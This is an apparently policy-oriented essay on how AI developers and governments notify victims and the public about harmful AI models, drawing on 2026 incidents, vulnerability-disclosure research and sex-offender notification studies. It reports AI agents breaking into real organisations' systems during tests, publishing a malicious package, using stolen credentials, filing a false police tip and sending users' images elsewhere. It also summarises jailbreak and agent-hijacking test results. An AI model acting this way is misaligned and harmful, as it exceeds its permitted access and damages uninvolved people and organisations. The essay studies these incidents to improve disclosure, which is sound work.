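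OpenAI notified the maker of a faulty product much more quickly. On 5 July it found that its agents had taken over Artifactory, a program it uses to store software packages, and the next day it told the maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI didn't have to identify a victim first, because it already knew who made the product.

Victims can be misidentified even after the facts are known. Forlini reports that Modal Labs, a cloud company, at first appeared to be another victim. Hugging Face then corrected its report, saying that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the agents had used an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. The customer needed the warning most, but only Modal would have known how to reach it. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had used accounts on four outside services during the attack, and that it would continue to notify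 the services' owners directly. The account holders also need to be told, because they must change their passwords.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and the firm that had built the tests, and it published its account on 30 July.

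The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. It was still trying to reach the third when it published. The account named none of them, which prevented attackers from using the news to find the third organisation but also prevented that organisation from recognising itself. Withholding the names seems right for a few days. If a victim doesn't respond for weeks, the developer could ask the national cybersecurity agency or the victim's internet provider to pass the message on.

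Who counted as a victim was not always obvious. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it before the public registry removed it about an hour later. Claude then took and used a security company's credentials. Anthropic counted that company as affected and also informed the registry. A cautious sender would also try to warn the owners of the other systems, because they had run the package too and only they can check what it did.

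In a September follow-up, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but its warning to the victim of the January incident came more than six months after the incident.

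Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of why Claude attacked real systems. In July it wrote that Claude believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had been in a hurry to publish the July explanation. Victims need to know quickly what the model did, when, and with which accounts. The developer can explain the model's reasons in a later report.

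### Notices that reached the wrong inbox

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI emailed the public mailbox of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later. Services Australia informed the country's cybersecurity centre on 15 September, and the responsible minister heard later that week. The prime minister's office heard over the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government too.

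The email did include the flaw that the agent had found. But Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public the next day, called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. A phone call to the cybersecurity centre on 10 September, with an engineer on the line, might have given officials a clear account of the facts in an afternoon.

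The portal held only aggregate statistics, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's personal records. If the portal had held patients' files, far more harm could have occurred in those 12 days.

By 25 September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. According to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, OpenAI sends a notice when a model may have bypassed a site's security controls, made the site harder to use, or otherwise harmed it through misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. OpenAI expected the review to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been slower than it would like and said it was putting the most severe cases first.

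That order of work is sensible, but the developer can misjudge severity because it sees only its own side of the incident. For example, a public page that a model read in an unusual way may be one its owner published by mistake. A short early notice ("our model did this on your site; we are still working out whether it matters") would let the owner check.

Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police drew a similar complaint. On 18 July, while performing example tasks on random web pages, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them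 the following day. The police called it "unacceptable" that finding the tip and telling them about it had taken two months. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* adds that the police had known nothing about the tip before the notice.

### When the deadline should start

In the police complaint case, the notice came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took nine more days to give notice. In the July cases, it took three days to tell the victims, but the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

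A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would therefore not cover most of the delay, and could even give the developer a reason not to look for incidents. A deadline that starts when the incident occurs would be unfair, since the developer may miss it before learning of the incident.

The law could instead set separate deadlines for reviewing logs and notifying victims. If developers had to review the logs of every test within 30 days and notify victims within three days of finding an incident, the Philadelphia police would have heard by 20 August, 48 days earlier than they did, and Services Australia by 21 July instead of 10 September. This assumes that the review would have caught both incidents, and Anthropic's first search shows that reviews can miss them. But repeating the review every month would give developers several chances to notice that they had overlooked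 a set of logs.

Until October the United States had no such rule for AI incidents. The White House's framework for AI companies contained no process for public incident reporting, Congress had passed no law on the subject, and the industry had no formal process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The European and Californian deadlines cover reports to governments, not to victims. In a 2 September letter, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about its internal rules for reporting incidents to affected parties and the government.

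On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the false tip and other incidents, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. How much this helps will depend on when the deadline starts and who counts as affected. At least 53 times, an OpenAI agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. A rule that covered only website owners would leave out the people who supplied those images, who are also affected.

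### Who decides whether to publish

According to Gândul, OpenAI's policy is to give each organisation the facts and let it decide whether and when to make the incident public. Some may conclude that nothing worrying happened, and others may want to fix a weakness first. Anthropic left the government agencies out of its October report for a similar reason. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the agencies had asked the company not to expose weaknesses in their systems.

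A victim may also prefer silence because the incident is embarrassing. If H copied patients' files from a hospital with poor security, the hospital might never tell the patients, and other hospitals would not learn what H can do. The developer can avoid most of this conflict by publishing what its model did without naming the victim, as Anthropic did in July. Withholding the name should not release the hospital from its duty to inform its patients.

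Only the developer is in a position to publish some incidents. OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers pieced the story together from the wiki's edit history and published it on 4 September, and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters, cited in Nolan (2026), quoted unnamed staff who said employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. The wiki's disuse is a poor reason for secrecy, because the next site the agents use may belong to a hospital.

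### One flaw in several developers' models

Anthropic searched its records because it had read about OpenAI's incident. So the public statement of 21 July also served as a warning to a rival, and within three days it had led to the discovery of three more sets of victims. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet from a test in late May, and according to Casar's letter, one of Anthropic's incidents happened in June. If OpenAI had told other developers to check whether their own tests were sealed off, Anthropic might have found the open connection in time to prevent some of the harm. But OpenAI's senior incident staff did not yet understand what had happened, so they had little to pass on.

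Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models can share flaws as well as testing mistakes. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a model answer harmful questions. The same strings often worked on other companies' hosted models, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

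Someone who finds a flaw like this has to tell every developer whose model may have it, and each may have its own form, rules and definition of a flaw. FLARE-AI is designed to replace these separate reports with a single report that goes to many recipients. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts.

For example, a researcher might find a jailbreak that works on H and W. She would fill in one form listing the versions she tested, the steps to repeat the attack and the harm it could do. H's developer would get the full method so that it could train a filter. W's developer would also get the full method, for use in the next release. Companies that host copies of W would need only enough detail to block the attack on their own computers. A hospital that uses either model would get advice without the method.

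Sending everybody the same report creates a timing problem. H's developer might have a repair ready in two weeks, while a smaller company might need ten. If H's developer then announces what it repaired, attackers can try the same jailbreak on the smaller company's model. If everyone waits for the slowest developer, H's customers go ten weeks without knowing about a flaw that attackers may already have found. A coordinator could set one publication date and let each developer install its repair quietly before then. The coordinator should bring the date forward if attacks begin.

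The leading developers already have a more limited arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Competitors who trust one another with such information can act on it quickly. But W's developer may not be a member, and an independent researcher who wants to report a flaw is not one. A scheme that covers everyone with the flaw therefore has to be open to non-members, and FLARE-AI's single report would give them a way in.

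### Confidentiality agreements

Developers often ask outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements before giving them access to a model. If the agreement covers everything a tester learns, a tester who finds a jailbreak in H cannot tell W's developer that it probably works on W, and may not be able to warn the hospital either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue against such broad agreements.

Developers have several reasons for wanting testers to keep what they learn confidential. Testers may see an unreleased product or learn how its safeguards work. If they find a working jailbreak, the developer needs time to repair the flaw before others can misuse it. Some developers also fear that a tester will publish an alarming result before anyone has checked it. And a developer that could not rely on secrecy might stop inviting testers, so fewer people would find flaws.

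These reasons justify secrecy about particular things for a limited time. An agreement could protect the model's weights, plans for unreleased products and the working recipe for an attack, and still allow three kinds of disclosure:

- The tester may tell another developer at once if its model appears to have the same flaw.
- She may tell a regulator or coordinator at any time.
- She may publish the existence of the flaw, without the recipe, after a fixed period such as 90 days.

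The last fear, about unchecked results, calls for a right to reply, and the developer can have that without a veto.

The investigations of 2026 suggest that developers can accept looser terms when they need outsiders to believe the findings. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to assess the Hugging Face incident, and the groups were to publish their own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. Both companies made these arrangements under heavy public pressure, so it's uncertain whether they would offer the same terms for routine testing.

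### What happens to warnings sent by email

Even the right organisation may not act on a warning it receives. Computer scientists have measured the effect of warnings by searching the internet for machines with known security flaws, emailing some of the owners, and comparing the share who fixed the flaw with the share in a group that received no warning.

The best-known test followed the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords. It became public on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. Three weeks after the announcement, they looked up contacts for about 150,000 machines that still had the flaw, divided the contacts at random into two groups, and emailed one group more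 than a week before the other. In that time, owners repaired 39.5% of the machines in the warned group and 26.8% in the other.

The emails raised the repair rate by nearly half, even though Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks. Out of every 1,000 machines, the warning led to about 127 extra repairs, but roughly 600 remained vulnerable.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) tested which kind of message works best by warning thousands of organisations about several problems, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient (the network's listed contact or a national computer emergency team), the amount of detail, the language, and whether the message linked to a website with more information. Messages that went directly to the network's contact and included the details worked best, and about 11% more of those contacts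 acted than in the group that received no warning. Most contacts still did nothing, and many who acted repaired only some of their machines. Sending the message again did not help.

The result about national teams matters for AI because a developer that has found 50 victims in 20 countries may be tempted to give the list to governments and do nothing more. Notifying victims directly can also go wrong, as in the Australian case, where the notice sat in a general mailbox. It would be safer to notify both the governments and the victims, and to keep trying until a named person replies.

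The main obstacle to warning owners of ordinary websites is reaching them. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock and colleagues studied more than 44,000 vulnerable sites and sent 35,832 reports through channels such as standard addresses, registered contacts and hosting companies. Only 2,064 (5.8%) got through. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

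Getting more reports through would lead to more repairs than improving the message would. With 5.8% of reports getting through and 40% of readers acting, about 2.3% of reports lead to a repair. A message that persuaded 80% of readers would raise this to 4.6%. Getting 60% of reports through, with the same message, would raise it to 24%. That last gain would probably be smaller in practice, since owners who are hard to reach may also be less inclined to act.

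In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock and colleagues (2018) then used an experiment with more than 24,000 domains to investigate why so many warnings fail. Spam filters blocked some messages. Some recipients did not trust a warning from a stranger, and others believed it but hesitated to fix their site. The researchers also tried the telephone and social media, but neither looked more promising than email.

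These experiments may understate how well a warning about an AI system would work. The researchers were strangers writing about something that might happen, while a developer or government office would be reporting something that had already happened, with times and account names the victim could check. The developer or office would also have far fewer people to reach. Nobody could phone the operators of 35,832 websites, but if an office had to call 500 hospitals and each call took half an hour, 16 people could finish the 250 hours of calls in two days.

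The office could also solve much of the contact problem in advance. Each hospital could register a name and an out-of-hours telephone number when it starts using AI systems, and the office could ring the number twice a year to check that someone answers. Organisations that never register could still publish a security contact on their websites in a standard file called security.txt, which takes a few minutes to set up.

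Hospitals also need a way to tell real warnings from fake ones, because an attacker could send a fake warning to frighten staff into installing a "repair" or handing over a password. The office should never ask for passwords or send files with its first notice. It should give each warning a reference number and ask the hospital to confirm the warning by calling a phone number it already has on file.

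## Notifying the wider public

An office can ring a hospital whose number it has on file, but it has no list of everyone who has downloaded W or of the clinics those people might later attack. To reach them, it has to make a public announcement, which attackers can also read.

### Who counts as the community

Under Megan's Law, the community is mostly whoever lives, works or studies near the offender. Distance means little for an AI system. H may run on computers in Oregon and give wrong doses to patients in Ohio, and someone with a copy of W can attack a hospital from another continent. The community has to be the people whom the danger can reach, so it differs from one danger to another:

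- If H gives wrong doses, the community is its users, including patients who may not know that software drafts their messages.
- If W can break into hospital networks, it is the whole health sector, most of which has never used W.
- If W can copy a voice from a short recording, it is the people W can imitate, plus the relatives and bank clerks who will get the calls.
- If a system could help someone start an epidemic, it is everyone.

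Before the body names a system in a public notice, it should ask what readers would do differently if they knew the name. People who use the system could stop using it. Hospitals that fear an attack gain much less, because they need mostly the same repairs whichever model the attacker uses. A grandfather who gets a call in his granddaughter's voice can't tell which model produced it. He needs to know that such calls happen, and that he should hang up and call her back.

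### Five steps to a public notice

In the six-tier scheme, every listing normally enters the public record within 30 days, and people can look it up there. A public notice is for people who aren't looking. The body could prepare one in five steps:

1. Decide that narrower warnings are not enough, because the body can't identify or contact everyone who needs to know.
2. Choose the audience, and the newspapers, trade groups or broadcasters that it follows.
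3. Decide whether to name the system or only describe what it can do.
4. Say what to do, starting with the step that protects people most for the least work.
5. Set a date for confirming, correcting or withdrawing the notice, and send any correction through the same channels.

Governments already publish several kinds of warning about AI, but most of them leave out the advice, the date for correction, or both.

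### Government tests of named models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing centre in the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published test results for three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

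A hospital whose software reads incoming email and runs on DeepSeek could respond to the hijacking result by changing the model or stopping the software from sending messages by itself. The announcement did not include this advice, but it did include findings on price, market share and Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but a reader could take the announcement for an advertisement for American products and ignore the hijacking result.

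The centre's later reports vary in how useful they are as warnings. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covered the model's abilities, censorship and downloads, but not its resistance to misuse. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) tested only ability and cost, and found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. That finding is as useful to a criminal looking for a cheap model as it is to a hospital choosing software.

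CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to a safety notice. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack. The report warns that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. The report also says that CAISI tested a compressed version of the weights, downloaded and run on its own servers, so customers of Z.ai's online service know that their results might differ.

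On 23 July 2026, up to four days before Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

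An attacker who succeeds only one time in ten can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real hospital might notice the first few attempts.

The two laboratories concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their page offered defenders no advice, although a few days' notice would have given a hospital time to close some exposed logins. An attacker who read it learned that Kimi K3 was better at this than any earlier open-weight model the laboratories had tested, that its safeguards would not hinder an attack, and roughly when to download it. The trade publication TechInformed put the completed attack in its headline. The laboratories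 were reporting test results and probably weren't writing for hospitals, but nobody else published a version for hospitals. The page is marked as updated on 12 August, with no explanation of what changed.

### The Five Eyes warning

A month earlier, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a warning that named no model or company (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They expected the most advanced AI to transform both attack and defence within months. Their advice to organisations, which they acknowledged was not new, was to cut unnecessary connections, install security updates faster, deal with systems that no longer get updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in.

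The advice works against H, W, altered copies of W and models that nobody has built yet, and it doesn't help attackers choose between them. But it doesn't help the safety officer choose a supplier either. It also has no review date, although the agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. The organisations that most need the advice may be least able to follow it. ifeng's *关于AI大模型，“五眼联盟”发出警告* (2026) quotes Olivia Shen, a security expert at the University of Sydney, who said that large companies had usually already paid for good defences, while small and medium-sized ones were easy targets.

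The statement left out names, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, reporting on it, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak as examples. An agency that withholds a name should expect journalists to supply one, and they may pick the wrong model. It could prepare a short answer, for example that many models have the ability and the repairs are the same for all of them.

### Bans and incident databases

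A ban on an app gives the public a much clearer instruction. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices on security grounds. People can also use a model without the app. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends no data to the company, so Italy's objection mostly doesn't apply, but a malicious email can still hijack the software. A notice about an app should therefore state whether the danger lies in the app, the company's handling of data, or the model.

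Restrictions can also push people towards open models, which carry different dangers. ifeng reported that the American order against Fable 5 raised fears of political interference with closed models and drew more attention to open ones. If customers leave H for W after a warning, they may get a model with fewer safeguards and no developer who can repair their copy.

Public incident databases record what has already happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. Its entry on Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, shows the limits of automating this work. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for classifying the event as an incident. The reasons mention harm to property, but the labels for the type of harm are "Human or fundamental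 rights" and "Reputational". The entry names Claude without a version, gives no advice, and comes with a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. It would be a poor notice for a hospital, but a listing body could use such entries to estimate how complete its own list is.

The AI Vulnerability Database identifies systems more exactly. One entry (AVID, 2026) lists the model as Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, developed by Moonshot AI and run by Together AI. The results table shows three passes out of three on both measures, so a model can be listed in the database without having failed a test.

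Some critics want databases to collect less. In the R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, institute researcher Adam Thierer warned that sweeping reporting rules would burden companies and produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. That focus works well for public notices, since people stop reading frequent ones, but the data behind them should also include minor complaints, for the same reason that the office logs every request.

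### When a notice helps attackers

The main objection to naming a dangerous model is that doing so could help people who want one find it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his categories apply to W.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the text of a jailbreak, which the public tier already leaves out. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. The idea that AI can break into hospitals was once such a hazard, but the Five Eyes statement and several published tests have made it common knowledge. The remaining hazard is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Anyone can already download W, but attackers have thousands of models to choose from, and an official notice would direct them to W.

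Secrecy is also risky, because clumsy attempts to hide something suggest that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If a government quietly ordered every download site to remove W, attackers would conclude that W was worth having and look for another copy.

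Bostrom set out to catalogue these hazards, not to weigh them against the benefits of information. A rough calculation can do that for W, with invented figures. Suppose 20 criminal groups use W, and each attacks 50 hospitals a year, chosen at random. If 60% of hospitals are vulnerable, the groups' 1,000 attacks lead to 600 break-ins. A notice persuades some hospitals to make repairs, but it also brings W to the attention of new groups:

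| Notice | Groups using W | Vulnerable hospitals | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60% | 600 |
| Describes the danger, gives advice, no name | 21 | 51% | 536 |
| Names W, gives advice | 23 | 48% | 552 |
| Names W, no advice | 23 | 57% | 656 |

Naming W makes the danger more concrete, so slightly more hospitals act. In this example, though, the two extra groups outweigh that gain, and naming W without advice is worse than saying nothing.

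More generally, let *r* be the fraction by which the notice cuts the share of vulnerable hospitals, and *g* the fraction by which it increases the number of attackers. Break-ins fall only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) < 1, or *g* < *r* / (1 − *r*).

A notice that cuts the vulnerable share from 60% to 48% has an *r* of 20%, so it does net harm if the number of attackers rises by more than 25%, or five groups. In the Heartbleed experiment, emails to the owners of vulnerable machines cut the number left unrepaired by about 17%. With that reduction, the number of attackers could rise by 21% before the notice did net harm. A public announcement would probably persuade fewer people than a direct email. If it cut the vulnerable share by only 5%, one new group would cancel almost all the benefit.

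The result also depends on how attackers choose their targets. Suppose there are 5,000 hospitals and the groups can scan for weak ones before they attack. The notice reduces the number of vulnerable hospitals from 3,000 to 2,400, but the groups need only 1,000 targets, so they break into as many as before. The risk shifts from the repaired hospitals to those still vulnerable. Each new group adds 50 break-ins, so the notice does net harm if it attracts even one new group.

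The argument for naming W is strongest when attackers will soon find it anyway. In the random-attack example, if a notice with advice attracts six new groups that would never otherwise have heard of W, break-ins rise from 600 to 624. If those groups would have found W by themselves after three months, there would be 735 break-ins without the notice, so the notice prevents 111. Before naming an open-weight model, the body should therefore check download figures and criminal forums to see how well known the model already is. If W is still obscure, the body may also have to delay the entry in the public record beyond 30 days.

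### What the notice could say

For the attacks on hospitals, a first notice could leave W out:

> **To hospitals and clinics of any size, 4 December 2026.** AI models that anyone can download can now break into poorly protected hospital networks with little human help. We have seen this in tests on a replica network, but we do not know of an attack on a real hospital. By Friday 11 December, please turn off any remote login you do not need. Install all security updates on the rest, and require a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. If you can do only one this week, turn off the logins. These steps help whichever model an attacker uses. If you have no IT staff, ring the number on our website and we will take you through them. We will never ask for your password. We will confirm, correct or withdraw this notice by 4 January 2027.

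Suppliers that run W would still get its name and exact version directly. If W turned out to give patients wrong doses, the public notice should lead with the names of the products that contain it, since patients can refuse to use those products and attackers would gain very little from the names.

### What notification did in the offender schemes

No comparable study of public notices about AI models appears to exist, but the American offender laws have been in use for a long time. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, separated the effect of telling the public about offenders from the effect of registering them with the police. They used about 328,000 reported sex offences from 15 states, not including New Jersey.

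The states introduced their laws at different times. Texas, for instance, started its register in 1991 and opened it to the public in 1995. The registers also began at different sizes, from no one in Michigan to nearly 8,000 people in Massachusetts, whose register included past offenders. Prescott and Rockoff used these differences to distinguish two effects. If publicity deters people who are not on the register, it should do so even when the register is empty. If publicity changes the behaviour of registered people, the effect should grow with the number of registrants.

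Registration with the police alone appeared to reduce reported offences by 1.21 per 10,000 residents a year, or 13%, in a state with a register of average size (about 16 people per 10,000 residents). Most of the fall was in offences against people who knew the offender, such as neighbours and acquaintances, whom the police could most easily connect to a registrant.

Telling the public as well had a mixed effect. If *s* is the number of registrants per 10,000 residents, notification changed the yearly number of reported offences per 10,000 residents by about

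−1.17 + 0.082*s*.

Prescott and Rockoff attribute the fall of 1.17 to deterrence, since potential offenders did not want their names made public. They suggest that the rise with register size (*s*) comes from people already on the register, who lose jobs, homes and friends and so have less to lose by offending again. The two effects cancel out at about 14 registrants per 10,000 residents. With a small register of 4.7 per 10,000, notification prevented 0.78 offences. With a register of average size, it added 0.14, which could easily be chance.

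These explanations are inferences, because the data did not show whether the person who committed a given offence was on the register. Victims may also have reported offences more often once they knew of an offender nearby, though Prescott and Rockoff found little sign of this. When they allowed for a separate trend in each state, the deterrent effect shrank from 1.17 to 0.51 and was no longer statistically significant, but the increase with the size of the register remained. A later review, Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Ineffective, Costly, and Harmful* (2025), found no definitive evidence that the laws deter people who are not registered.

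*The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) combined 18 studies of whether registration and notification laws reduce reoffending. The pooled odds ratio was 0.962, where anything below 1 means less reoffending, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.685 to 1.351. The average effect could be anything from a 31% cut in the odds of reoffending to a 35% increase. Estimates from individual studies ranged from an 82% cut in the odds to odds 25 times as high.

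Zgoba and Mitchell conclude that the laws have no effect, but their interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm. They also treated registration and notification as a single policy and did not exclude weak studies. Their total of 474,640 people is too high because they counted the 328,260 offences in Prescott and Rockoff's data as people. The evidence gives little reason to expect much from public notification of offenders, and somewhat more reason to value a register that the authorities use.

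### What carries over to AI

A confidential register would probably also help with H's developer, because a regulator that knows which version of H is dangerous can watch the developer's repairs and check its logs, much as police watch a registrant. It would help less with W, because the regulator can't watch people it doesn't know about.

Deterrence could carry over too, because a developer that fears a public notice has a reason to test H properly before release. But the same fear gives it a reason to test less thoroughly if a frank report would make it look more reckless than a rival that never ran the test. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a signalling hazard. The body can reduce it by running its own tests on every developer's models and by stating in the notice when the developer itself reported the problem.

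Stigma may have the same perverse effect on companies as on offenders. If H's developer loses its careful customers and can't win them back by repairing H, it may stop paying for repairs and sell to customers who don't care. This is another reason to publish the required fix along with the listing.

Hospitals can avoid H more easily than families can avoid a neighbour, so warning users about AI systems may work better than warning the public about offenders did. But too many warnings could be a bigger problem with AI than with offenders. Prescott and Rockoff doubted that large registers overwhelmed the public, since a typical neighbourhood has only two or three registrants. AI systems aren't tied to neighbourhoods, so a hospital could receive every notice the body issues.

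None of these causes applies to a model. H has no job or friends to lose, so shame can't make it more dangerous, and W can't decide to behave better after reading about another model's listing. But a notice about W could attract people who want to obtain it, a risk that notices about sex offenders don't carry. The offender studies therefore can't show how much harm a notice would do by advertising W, and the calculation for W depends mostly on that harm.

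### The case for publicity

A developer is free to do nothing about a private warning, but a public one lets customers, journalists and legislators ask questions. On 13 August 2026, three weeks after the joint report on Kimi K3, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and asked how the department would deal with future Chinese models. He could not have done this so easily if the laboratories had sent the finding only to security agencies. However, his letter put pressure on the American government rather than on Moonshot, which had built the model.

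The letter also shows how fragile public reporting can be. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models and had lost two leaders since April. A government may want to suppress results that embarrass an ally or publicise those that embarrass a rival. CAISI chose the benchmarks for its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. A listing body could go further and commit in advance to publishing something by a fixed date about every model it tests, even if it has to leave out the details.

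The other argument for publicity is that it can reach people whom direct warnings miss. Researchers who tried to warn website owners directly failed to reach most of them. A rural clinic with no IT staff may never register an emergency contact, and its manager may never open an email from a government office she hasn't heard of. She might still hear on the local radio that hospitals should turn off remote logins they don't need, and ask the person who set up the computers whether the clinic has any.

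## Recognising copies and modified versions

Suppose the person who set up the clinic's computers finds an AI model on one of them, in a file called clinic-helper-v2. The record lists W but not clinic-helper-v2. The file could still be W or a modified version of it, and the record can't help the clinic until somebody works out what the file is.

People who download W can change it in five common ways:

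- They give it a new name.
- They compress it by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it runs on a cheaper computer. Engineers call this quantization.
- They fine-tune it on their own data.
- They merge it, which means blending its weights with those of another model.
- They train a different model on its outputs. Engineers call this distillation, and the new model need not contain any of W's weights.

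All of these changes except renaming produce a new model derived from W. The table shows which changes each kind of identifier survives, starting with the weakest. Comparing outputs comes last because it works without the file, although it is less reliable than comparing weights.

| Identifier | What the office needs | Renaming | Compression | Fine-tuning | Merging | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
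| Name | The name | No | If the maker keeps it | If the maker keeps it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Declared ancestry | The model's web page | Yes | If declared | If declared | If declared | If declared |
| Hash | The file | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Signed release | The file and its signature | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mark embedded in the weights | Usually only answers, plus the developer's key | Yes | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Uncertain |
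| Comparison of weights | The weights | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually | No |
| Comparison of outputs | Only answers | Yes | Probably | Usually | Uncertain | Uncertain |

### Names and declared ancestry

Uploaders choose their models' names and can leave out anything that points to W. Even honest names are hard to search. Hugging Face had no single label for compressed models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) identified them by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", while excluding "unquantized".

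Hosted systems can also be misnamed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from. It audited 24 of the connections on sale, and some sold under one model's name gave answers characteristic of another. A hospital that buys "H" from a reseller could be using W.

Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model theirs came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these statements to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. They found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Some models were nearly 40 generations from the start of their family.

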